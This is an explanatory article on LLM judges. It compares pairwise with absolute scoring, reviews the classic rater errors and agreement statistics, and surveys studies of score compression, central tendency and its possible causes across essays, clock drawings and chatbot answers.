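# Pairwise comparison versus absolute rating scales for LLM judges

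## What an LLM judge does and how raters go wrong

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, usually text from another language model. Developers use these judges for chat replies, summaries, essays, advice and other text that a program can't check against an answer key. The judge normally works in one of two formats. In an absolute rating, also called pointwise scoring, it scores one answer on its own on a fixed scale. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. Much of the debate over which format to use starts from the observation that numeric scores tend to bunch in a narrow part of the scale, a problem that pairwise comparison avoids because it doesn't use a scale.

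### One answer in both formats

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge on a simple arithmetic problem. The problem was to find the total cost of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. One chatbot answered $295, but the correct total is $280.

Their standard prompt for an absolute rating contains the question, one answer, and an instruction to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the score. The pairwise prompt lists the same considerations but contains two answers, labelled A and B. It also includes an instruction to ignore the answers' order and length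 and the assistants' names. The judge replies with A, B, or C for a tie.

In the bookshop case, GPT-4 compared answers of $295 and $115. It called $295 correct and picked it, although it reached the correct answer, $280, when asked only to solve the problem. A sound judge giving an absolute rating would have marked $295 down, whereas a sound pairwise judge could at best have returned a tie (the letter C), which does not show whether both answers were right or both wrong.

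Some prompts don't allow a tie. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on training models from preferences, had GPT-4 Turbo briefly justify its choice and then end with a 1 or a 2, which made the comparison a forced choice. The researchers also randomized the order of the two responses. Papers use "pairwise" for either of two methods. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, call them pairwise ranking, where the judge states a preference, and pairwise scoring, a hybrid where the judge sees both answers in one prompt but gives each its own score.

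These prompts only list considerations. A rubric is a fuller set of written criteria that the judge is supposed to apply, often with a description of each score level. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used a partial rubric. Its prompt for news summaries defined coherence (sentences should build on one another and not form a heap of related facts) and had the model write its own evaluation steps, but it did not describe the levels between 1 and 5. Some later judges, such as Prometheus, take an explicit rubric as part of their input.

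The judge's output has several uses. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 rates each of a model's 160 replies out of 10, and the model's score is the average. In 2023, GPT-4 got 8.99, GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and the untuned LLaMA-13B got 2.61. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 instead compares a model's reply to each of 500 hard prompts with the reply of one fixed baseline model.

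Developers also use scores to select the best of several candidate answers. Reward models, which are trained to score answers, rate each candidate separately, and *JudgeBench* (2024) treats the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. A pairwise judge has to compare candidates two at a time instead, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, from 6 pairs for 4 answers to 190 pairs for 20.

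The remaining use is training, where a new model learns from a judge's scores or preferences. *FairJudge* (2026) names model evaluation and this kind of preference-based alignment as the main uses of LLM judges. Liu and colleagues worried early on that if a judge biased towards machine-written text supplied the reward, models would reinforce their own habits.

To select the best answer, a judge only has to get the ordering right. To apply a pass mark or give a reward whose size matters, it also has to get the placement right, meaning where the scores fall on the scale.

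### How pairwise judging became common

The practice took shape in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with the raters' 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues preferred comparison because a single grade may miss small differences between answers and because absolute scores probably shift more when the judge model changes. That same year, Liu and colleagues found two problems with ratings. One digit usually dominated the scores on some tasks, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and models gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so many texts tied. The available human data probably also encouraged comparison, since the public website Chatbot Arena collected votes as choices between two anonymous models, and a pairwise judge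 is the obvious kind to check against such votes. Still, the 2023 evidence for comparison was weaker than its later popularity suggests. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's separate grades into preferences, these also matched the human raters 85% of the time without ties. The two methods differed only when ties were counted, with the grades matching 60% of the time on first-turn questions and the pairwise verdicts 66%. For MT-Bench's own scores, Zheng and colleagues chose absolute grading because it was simpler and scaled better.

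### The classical rating errors

Psychologists have long known that people make systematic errors when they rate on scales. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, traced the list of these errors back to the early 1920s, when Thorndike described the halo effect and Kingsbury added raters who rate consistently high or low and a "fear of making distinctions". They found that later researchers used the same names for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

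A severe rater tends to score everything lower than a reference does, and a lenient rater tends to score everything higher. Raters show central tendency when they avoid both ends of the scale, so they score weak work too high and strong work too low. Range restriction, or scale compression, means using a narrower band of scores than the quality of the work warrants, anywhere on the scale. Halo occurs when a rater lets one overall impression affect the scores for criteria that should be scored separately.

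The invented scores below show the differences. Five answers, P to T, get marks from 0 to 10 for accuracy and then for clarity.

| Rater | P | Q | R | S | T | Mean | Range used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2, 5 | 4, 8 | 5, 2 | 6, 4 | 8, 6 | 5 | 2–8 |
| Severe | 0, 3 | 2, 6 | 3, 0 | 4, 2 | 6, 4 | 3 | 0–6 |
| Central tendency | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 5 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Bunched at 8 | 7, 8 | 8, 9 | 8, 7 | 8, 8 | 9, 8 | 8 | 7–9 |
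| Halo | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 | 5 | 2–8 |

The severe rater takes two points off every score and keeps the full spread. The rater with central tendency has the right average but only a third of the spread. The rater who bunches at 8 has that same narrow spread three points higher, so the scores are compressed and lenient but not central. Saal and colleagues stressed that central tendency implies range restriction, but not the reverse. The halo rater marks accuracy perfectly and copies each mark into the clarity column.

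All of this depends on the reference row, which real evaluations often lack. Without one, a high average may come from a lenient rater or from excellent work, and a narrow spread may accurately reflect five answers that are about equally good. The result can also depend on which statistic is used to measure leniency. Saal, Downey and Lahey had police sergeants rate their subordinates on two kinds of form. The average ratings indicated less leniency on one form, while the skew of the ratings indicated less on the other.

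Halo is the hardest of these errors to establish because good answers tend to be good in several respects at once. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of 12 LLM judges marking student essays, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore counted as halo only the correlation between sub-scores that the essays' estimated quality could not explain. A first comparison, across two different sets of essays, suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained human markers. When judges and humans marked the same essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans. Sunkavalli treats the question of how judges compare with humans on halo as open.

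### What the agreement statistics detect

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its scores with human scores, mostly using three statistics. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the items, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same score or verdict beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on a share *p* of items and would agree on a share *c* by chance alone, kappa is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Mean error is the average difference between the judge's scores and the reference scores. It can be signed, so that overshoots and undershoots cancel, or absolute, so that they add up.

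On the accuracy marks in the table they come out like this:

| Rater | Rank correlation | Kappa | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1.00 | −0.14 | −2 | 2.0 |
| Central tendency | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Bunched at 8 | 0.89 | −0.14 | +3 | 3.0 |

Severity does not affect rank correlation. The correlation drops for the two compressed raters only because whole numbers in a narrow band force ties. If the central rater had used half points (4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6), it would be 1.00 even though the scores would be just as compressed. Kappa does change with compression, but it is the same for the severe rater and the bunched rater, so it cannot distinguish the two faults. Signed error does not reveal central tendency because the positive and negative errors cancel. Every fault here increases absolute error, so it does not show which fault is present. Finding compression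 requires comparing the spread of the two sets of scores, or looking separately at the errors on weak and on strong work.

For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first step and then computes kappa. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports correlation and absolute error together. It uses kappa only for pass/fail decisions, where a judge that ranks the scripts well can still fail the wrong ones.

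Choosing a judge by its correlation with human marks can miss large differences in severity. Sunkavalli's 12 judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, yet every judge's correlation with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

*CliniCIRCA* (2026) reports a similar split in a different task, where an LLM judge counted errors in summaries of mental-health records and a human annotator checked the flags. The two counts had a rank correlation of 0.768, but their Lin's concordance coefficient, which falls when two sets of scores differ in level or spread even if their order matches, was 0.103. One summary, in which the judge flagged 100 errors and the annotator upheld 5, strongly affects the concordance coefficient, but the judge also overcounted by an average of 4.3 errors per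 summary. The paper recommends using the judge's ordering and disregarding its totals.

Raw agreement rates, the other common way to report a judge's performance, can be misleading because they include agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. By the formula above, that implies chance agreement of roughly 71%, which suggests that one verdict was much more common than the others. The paper instead attributes the gap to balanced labels, but those would lower chance agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a smaller gap, with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data, and attributes it to a dominant category.

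### Which humans the judge agrees with

All of these statistics use human scores as the standard. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the dataset on which G-EVAL reported its best-known result, gives reason to doubt that there is a single human standard. Two panels, one of experts and one of crowdworkers, rated machine-written summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5. One summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover ended a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and gave a clean summary of the same story 5.0. The crowdworkers gave the two summaries 2.8 and 3.4.

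Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored all 1,600 summaries with one LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared its ratings with each panel's separately. Across the four criteria, the judge's correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. A better judge would not have raised the correlation with the crowdworkers much. From the smallest model in the family to one 64 times larger, average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.55 with the experts but never exceeded 0.053 with the crowdworkers.

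The crowdworkers seem to have responded to the article more than to the summary. The data do not support carelessness as the explanation. Any one crowdworker predicted the average of the other four at better than 0.61, and the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Differences between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would give.

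Both panels were therefore reliable, meaning that their measurements repeat. Reliability does not guarantee validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to, and the crowd's ratings are close to useless for ranking summarisation systems. This does not show that the experts are right in general, because the result comes from one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. The experts also rated in two rounds and could see their colleagues' scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. The gap may be due as much to this difference in procedure as to who the raters were.

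## How judges spread their scores along a scale

To test a judge for scale compression, researchers fit a regression line that predicts its scores from reference scores, usually human ones. The slope is how many points the judge's score rises, on average, for each extra point in the reference score. A slope of 1 preserves the distance between weak and strong work. With a slope of 0.3, two essays that are ten points apart in the reference scores end up about three points apart in the judge's scores.

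For the accuracy marks in the invented table above, the severe rater has a slope of 1, because taking two points off every score leaves the distances between scores unchanged. The rater with central tendency and the rater who bunches at 8 both have a slope of 0.3, so the slope alone doesn't show where on the scale their scores are compressed. That depends on where the fitted line crosses the line of equal scores. For the rater with central tendency, the lines cross at 5, so weaker answers score too high and stronger ones too low. For the rater who bunches at 8, they cross at about 9.3, above the best answer in the set, so all five answers score too high.

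### What label noise does to the slope

A slope below 1 can result from imperfect correlation, even when the judge doesn't compress its scores. The slope equals the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores, multiplied by the ratio of the judge's standard deviation to the reference's. If the two standard deviations are equal and the correlation is 0.6, the slope is 0.6.

Some of the missing correlation comes from errors in the human scores. Among the essays that a rater puts at the bottom of the scale, some belong there and others are there because the rater was too harsh. A judge that scored every essay correctly would give the harshly rated essays higher scores than the rater did, so it would seem to avoid the bottom of the scale. The reverse happens at the top. This is regression to the mean. If true quality has variance *T* and the rater's errors have variance *E*,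 the slope of the perfect judge's scores against the rater's is *T*/(*T* + *E*), which is 0.75 when *E* is a third of *T*. Comparing spreads has the same problem, because rater error widens the spread of the human scores. In this example, the perfect judge's standard deviation would be 0.87 times the rater's, which is the square root of 0.75.

The right control is a second human who rated the same items independently. Label noise flattens the regression line between the two humans' scores in the same way, so the judge's slope should be compared with the human slope, not with 1. If human raters compress their scores too, this control shows only whether the judge compresses more than they do. The result also depends on which humans supply the scores. The judge that Narayanan tested had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers on SummEval, so its slope against their ratings would be close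 to zero however widely it spread its own scores.

### Clock drawings

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, looked for central tendency in a medical task. In the Clock Drawing Test, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers took 597 drawings from a US study of older people, with 100 at each score except 0, where the test data had only 97. They needed a balanced sample because a judge that avoids the ends of the scale loses little accuracy when few items belong there. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored each drawing from a prompt that briefly described all six levels.

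GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four, with 92% of its scores within one point of the human score. A vision model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the same study's scores reached 91%. But a 1 counts as accurate on this measure even when the human score is 0, and GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0. It also gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to only 3 of those 100.

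A possible remedy is to show the judge examples of each score. One study put 30 scored drawings in GPT-5's prompt, five for each level from 0 to 5. Separately, it removed the medical language, in case the clinical setting made the model cautious.

| GPT-5's prompt | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Correct on 0s | Correct on 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
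| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a good deal at the top of the scale but very little at the bottom. Even with them, GPT-5 misjudged almost half of the 5s and about 60% of the 0s.

The study had no second human rater, so it is harder to tell how much of this comes from the judge. Errors at the ends of a scale can only point towards the middle, whether the judge or the human rater makes them. Humans also gave only 97 0s in a test set of roughly 12,700 drawings, so a low rate of human errors on the other drawings could have produced a fair share of them. The trained vision model is a partial control because it was compared with the same labels. Its slope was only 0.049 higher than GPT-5's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.096. The two models differed more clearly in the direction of their errors. GPT-5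 erred towards the middle on 34% of the drawings and the vision model on 26%.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that humans scored 4, but to only 22 of those they scored 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can give the top score but tends to avoid it. The counts fit at least as well with a model that can't tell a 4 from a 5. The evidence is clearer at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that humans scored 0 and to only 2 of those they scored 1. It could separate the two levels but scored most of the 0s too high.

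### Student essays

On the Brazilian practice essays, marked out of 1,000, Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Across all the essays, the judges averaged 88 points below the human mark, so relative to that average they were about 150 points generous to the weakest essays and 128 points harsh on the strongest. Each essay had only one human mark, so regression to the mean inflates the pattern, and Sunkavalli treats the figures as upper bounds.

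Sunkavalli could check for compression properly on four sets of English school essays, because two trained raters had scored every essay. Sunkavalli sorted the essays into quality bands by one rater's scores and then measured the difference between the judges' scores and the other rater's. Since the other rater's errors played no part in the sorting, they average out within each band. On two of the sets, all 11 judges still in the study compressed their scores. The median slope of the difference across the bands was −0.72 points on a scale spanning 5 points in one set, and −3.28 points on a scale spanning 12 in the other. The same calculation with the human raters alone gave slopes in the opposite direction. A third set showed no compression. On the last set, of long narratives, the median slope was +2.04 points on a scale spanning 25, which means the judges put more distance between weak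 and strong essays than the human rater did.

The judges also differed far more in severity than the humans did. On the English sets, the average scores of the most lenient and most severe judges were 15 to 33% of the scale apart, while the two human raters differed by about 1%. All 11 judges scored below the human average on all four sets.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) tested more models on a single set of 1,000 US school essays. Of the scores given by their 18 open-weight models, 97% were a 2, 3 or 4 out of 6, compared with 85% of human raters' scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans had scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 also compressed its scores toward the middle of the scale, although they were only 0.01 points below the humans' on average.

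The study had no second rating of each essay, but agreement between human raters in earlier work on the same collection gives a rough estimate of how much label noise contributes. That agreement was 0.745, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily and is close to a correlation when two raters have similar averages and spreads. The average human score in the sample was 2.9, so a second human should average about 5.2 on the essays scored 6 and about 1.5 on those scored 1. On this estimate, label noise explains about two-fifths of the models' shortfall at each end. The rest looks like real central tendency, although only ten essays had a 6.

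Essay length complicates this reading. Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. If a judge gives little credit for length, its scores will look compressed next to those of markers who give a lot, even if it has no tendency to avoid awarding a 6.

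University coursework produced the flattest lines. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On the 608 assignments held out for testing, the slopes were between 0.25 and 0.30, and the marks clustered around 61 out of 100. With the three models combined, work with a human mark below 50 scored 11.6 marks too high on average, and first-class work (70 and above) scored 11.9 marks too low.

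Here too, each assignment had a single human mark. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between human markers of 0.47 to 0.93 on comparable material. Even a correlation of 0.47 would imply a human slope well above 0.30, if the markers had similar spreads. The spread of the models' marks was 0.46 to 0.83 of the human spread, depending on the model and university. This is weaker evidence, because if two human markers correlated at only 0.47, even a perfect judge would have just 0.69 of the human spread.

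The researchers also told the models to counter the tendency to squeeze marks into the middle, but no model became more accurate, and Claude became less so. Stretching the marks afterwards to match the human spread didn't solve the problem either. It meant multiplying the distances between marks by 1.4 to 2.1, which enlarged the errors on individual assignments along with the real differences. For Claude, shifting the marks upward reduced the mean absolute error to 6.71 marks, but adding the stretch raised it to 7.58.

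### Compression low on the scale

To reduce halo, Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each of the five Brazilian criteria in a separate call. This roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16. The test didn't measure whether separate calls also widened the range of scores.

Other evidence suggests that scoring each criterion in a separate call doesn't eliminate compression. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The LLMs also scored one criterion at a time. On 258 essays by learners of English, with six traits on a five-level scale, the slopes ranged from 0.29 for one of the two ways of querying Jev to 0.44 for Gemini. Regressing one human rater's scores on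 the other's gave a slope of 0.50.

Those numbers understate the gap, because the judges were compared with the average of two human ratings, rounded to a whole level, which is less noisy than a single rating. If two equally noisy raters have a slope of 0.50 between them, a judge that used the scale as they do would have a slope of about 0.67 against their average. Slopes also varied widely across traits, from 0.14 to 0.54 for individual judges, so a pooled slope can hide large differences between criteria.

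These judges compressed their scores toward the low end of the scale, rarely using the top levels but using the bottom level more often than humans did. After rounding, 36% of the human labels were at levels 4 and 5, while no judge in this comparison put more than 4.2% of its scores there. Human raters used level 1 only 11 times in 3,096 ratings, whereas Gemini used it 30 times in 1,548 and Luna used it 376 times.

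When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every score by one level, Gemini's exact agreement with the labels rose from 29.8% to 59.6%. Two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. Adding a constant shifts all the scores but leaves the gaps between them unchanged, except where scores hit the top of the scale. It therefore can't correct central tendency, where a judge scores weak work too high and strong work too low.

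### Bunching at the top and at the midpoint

LLM judges often score chatbot answers too high. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 models rated one preferred and one rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and some models, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. LLM scores for conference papers have followed a similar pattern, falling between 6 and 8.

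A rejected answer may still be good, so the number of ties is more informative than the averages. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the answer that GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as agreement raised the figure to 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties. On the ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%, but the share of pairs in which Llama scored the other answer higher rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. The comparison has no human score for each answer, so it can't be used to calculate the slope of Llama's scores against human judgment.

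Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, found that one model's scores clustered near the midpoint of the scale. In the study, 673 participants each watched two short Instagram videos and rated them from 1 to 7 on 17 items, covering qualities such as emotional arousal and novelty. Two models received the same videos with a profile of the viewer and predicted that viewer's ratings. Qwen 3 Omni's predictions averaged 3.9, close to the midpoint of 4, and had a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 1.43 for the human ratings. Gemini 3 Flash's predictions averaged 2.66, lower than the human average of 3.51.

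This is indirect evidence about judges, because the models were simulating survey participants, not assessing quality. Qwen's narrow spread may also be partly appropriate, because the human raters had an intraclass correlation (the share of variation that raters have in common) of only 0.29. With agreement that low, even a model that predicted each video's average reaction perfectly would have a standard deviation of about 0.77. Qwen's low correlation with the human ratings, 0.24, is a clearer fault than its narrow range.

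### How general central tendency is

LLM judges commonly use less of the scale than human raters do, but the evidence doesn't support treating central tendency, the pull of scores towards the middle, as their default. The strongest evidence for it comes from the 18 models that Rangel and Davalos tested, which scored items at the low end too high and items at the high end too low, by more than label noise would explain. GPT-5's scores for the worst clock drawings also support it. The British coursework marks show the same pattern, but there was no second marker to check them against. But in the two studies that had two human ratings for each essay, the compressed scores were below the human average.

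Some of the supporting cases are also only loosely "central". The coursework marks clustered around 61 on a scale from 0 to 100, well above the midpoint but close to the marks that students usually get. Where a model's scores cluster can also change with the task. Gemini 3 Flash averaged within two marks of the human markers at each of the three universities, but its video ratings were 0.85 points too low on a seven-point scale.

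Some judges exaggerate differences instead, as with the long narratives in Sunkavalli's data. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes an LLM judge that compared raw source code reconstructed from compiled programs with a version that a model had cleaned up. The judge's average gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as a human rater's on the same 20 pairs, although their rankings were similar. The comparison had only one human rater, so either the rater or the judge could be wrong.

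Most of this evidence comes from models that are no longer the strongest available. Rangel and Davalos also ran Claude Fable 5.1 on 50 of their essays, and its agreement with the human scores was 0.748, about the same as between two human raters. A sample that small would normally include only three or four essays that humans scored 5 or 6, too few to tell whether the model still scores the best essays too low.

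## Why the scores bunch together

An LLM judge writes a score the way it writes any other text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one. Where the score belongs, most of the probability falls on the numbers of the scale. The judge's rating therefore starts as a set of probabilities, such as 55% for a 7 and 35% for an 8. The software usually reports the most likely score, called the mode, and discards the rest.

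Scores can bunch together for two reasons. The judge's probabilities for each possible score may be nearly the same for good answers as for bad ones, or they may differ in ways the reported score doesn't reflect.

### From probabilities to one number

The invented probabilities below show how a score can hide a difference. A judge rates two answers separately on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Answer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mode | Mean |
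|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 55% | 35% | 5% | 7 | 7.40 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 55% | 5% | 0% | 7 | 6.55 |

The judge's most probable score is 7 for both answers, so they tie if only that score is used. But the rest of the probability skews towards 8 for answer A and 6 for answer B, so the mean, which weights each score by its probability, puts A ahead by 0.85 points.

Wang and colleagues measured how much accuracy the mode gives up. They had four models score answers from 1 to 9 and checked whether the answer that people preferred got the higher score, counting a tie as half right. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered pairwise formats as well as absolute ratings. These are the results for absolute ratings on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, when the judges gave a score without explaining it first:

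| Judge | Accuracy with mode | Accuracy with mean | Pairs tied by mode | Mean's accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

The two methods were about equally accurate on pairs where the mode didn't produce a tie, so nearly all the gain came from breaking ties.

Asking the judge for an explanation before the score makes the mean less useful. The mean's lead over the mode fell from 4.0 percentage points to 2.3, and the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution for a single answer fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. Wang and colleagues think the distribution narrows because the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. Many current judges reason before they score, so averaging may help them less than these 2025 results suggest.

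### Shrinkage towards an expected average

The probabilities may also bunch together, possibly because an uncertain rater makes smaller errors on average by staying close to a typical score.

Suppose a rater has a noisy impression *s* of an answer's quality and expects answers of this kind to average *m*. If *T* and *E* are again the variances of true quality and of the rater's errors, and both follow normal distributions, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is a weighted mean:

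estimate = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *T*/(*T* + *E*)

If the expected average is 6 and the impression is 9, the best estimate is 8.25 when *E* is a third of *T*, and 7.5 when the two are equal. An impression of 3 gives 3.75 and 4.5 in the same two cases. The noisier the impression, the closer the scores move to 6, even though each score is the best available guess.

Shrinkage pulls scores towards the average that the rater expects, wherever that lies on the scale. A rater who expects most chatbot answers to deserve an 8 will bunch scores around 8. Shrinkage could therefore explain bunching almost anywhere, so the explanation is hard to refute unless researchers know what the rater expects.

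People seem to estimate this way. In *Why Do Categories Affect Stimulus Judgment?* (2000), Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea studied how people reproduce simple quantities, such as the length of a line, from memory. The answers were biased towards the average of the category, and the researchers argued that this bias makes estimates more accurate overall. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) examines whether language models trained only to predict text develop a similar strategy for estimating magnitudes. Even if they do, grading an essay is a very different task from estimating a length.

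For LLM judges, shrinkage remains a conjecture until someone tests it directly, because the evidence so far is indirect and mixed. It fits the clock drawings, where GPT-5 used the top score more when its prompt gave it more information. It doesn't fit the long school narratives, where the judges spread their scores more widely than a human rater did. A direct test would make the same answers harder to assess and check whether the scores move closer together. It could also change the average quality of the other answers in the prompt and check whether the scores move in the same direction.

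### Habitual numbers

Judges also favour particular numbers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o assess MT-Bench answers in writing and then score them from 1 to 99. The average probability was 0.036 for each multiple of 5 and only 0.002 for each number next to a multiple of 5. Together, the 19 multiples of 5 on the scale took about 68% of the probability. *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in grades from 1 to 100 for 1,000 student essays. The most common score across its experiments was 65.

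A preference for multiples of 5 makes a scale coarser but not narrower, since a judge can still give scores from 5 to 95. A preference for a single score does narrow the range, and Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found a judge that preferred 4 in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Changing the order or labels of the score levels had some effect but didn't fundamentally change the distribution of scores for most of their judges.

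A judge might give many 65s because many essays deserve about 65. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the quality of the work from the judge's tendency to give certain numbers by changing the scale and keeping everything else fixed. GPT-5-mini answered questions from six benchmarks, then scored the same answers on thirteen scales, from familiar ones such as 0–10 to odd ones such as 0.74–1.48. The researchers converted every score to a range of 0 to 100 and used the 0–5 scale as the reference. Across the other twelve scales, the score differed from the reference by more than 10 points in 14.2% of cases and by more than 20 in 5.7%.

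Rounding may explain some of the smaller shifts, because neighbouring whole numbers on a 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion. It can't explain what happened when Kim and colleagues moved the ends of a scale that was always one point wide. Here they used a 0–100 scale as the reference:

| Scale | Cases that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 3.0–4.0 | 15.9% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 59.2% |
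| 6.0–7.0 | 16.0% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 81.5% |

On the 6.2–7.2 scale, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, it had given the maximum in 78.9% of cases. It apparently still judged most answers excellent but chose a familiar number just below the maximum. A range of 1.3–2.04 caused little trouble because the familiar number 2.0 is almost the maximum.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes, since only the scale changed. But round numbers explain only part of the bunching, because the most common score on the 3.7–4.7 scale was 4.6. Kim and colleagues say the underlying mechanism is unclear.

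The effect also depends on the task and the judge. On average, 19.9% of cases moved by more than 10 points on four benchmarks that call for judgement, such as writing, compared with 11.8% on four where a program or an answer key can check the answer. When Kim and colleagues compared the 0–5 scale with the 0.74–1.48 scale for other judges, the share of cases that moved by more than 10 points was 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

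### Conventions that the prompt leaves out

On a 1 to 5 scale, a 5 could mean flawless or just very good. Human raters often learn which is meant from training sessions or sample answers, while an LLM judge may have only a short description of each level.

Kim and colleagues tested one convention by telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent response. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this cut the share of maths answers scored more than 10 points away from the 0–5 reference from 64.8% to 3.2%. For Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because "fully correct" has a clear meaning in maths, whereas "excellent" leaves it almost as unclear as before which chat replies should get the maximum. Listing the permitted scores helped less, leaving 25.4% of the maths answers and 93.7% of the Arena-Hard replies more than 10 points away.

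A judge can also follow a convention it associates with the numbers on a scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, using three prompts and four scales. They converted all scores to a 1–7 scale and compared them with the average of 10 or 15 human ratings. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points.

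Most of that came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence rated 0 for this reason becomes a 4 after conversion, which is the middle of the toxicity scale. Longer prompts that described each level reduced the problem. Among the other scales, the choice changed the average toxicity rating by only 0.07 points.

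These effects are much smaller than those Kim and colleagues found. The judges in this study had an easier task, rating single sentences on mostly familiar scales, and their average scores were typically within 0.11 points of the human average. Scale design seems to matter most when the task is open-ended or the range is unusual.

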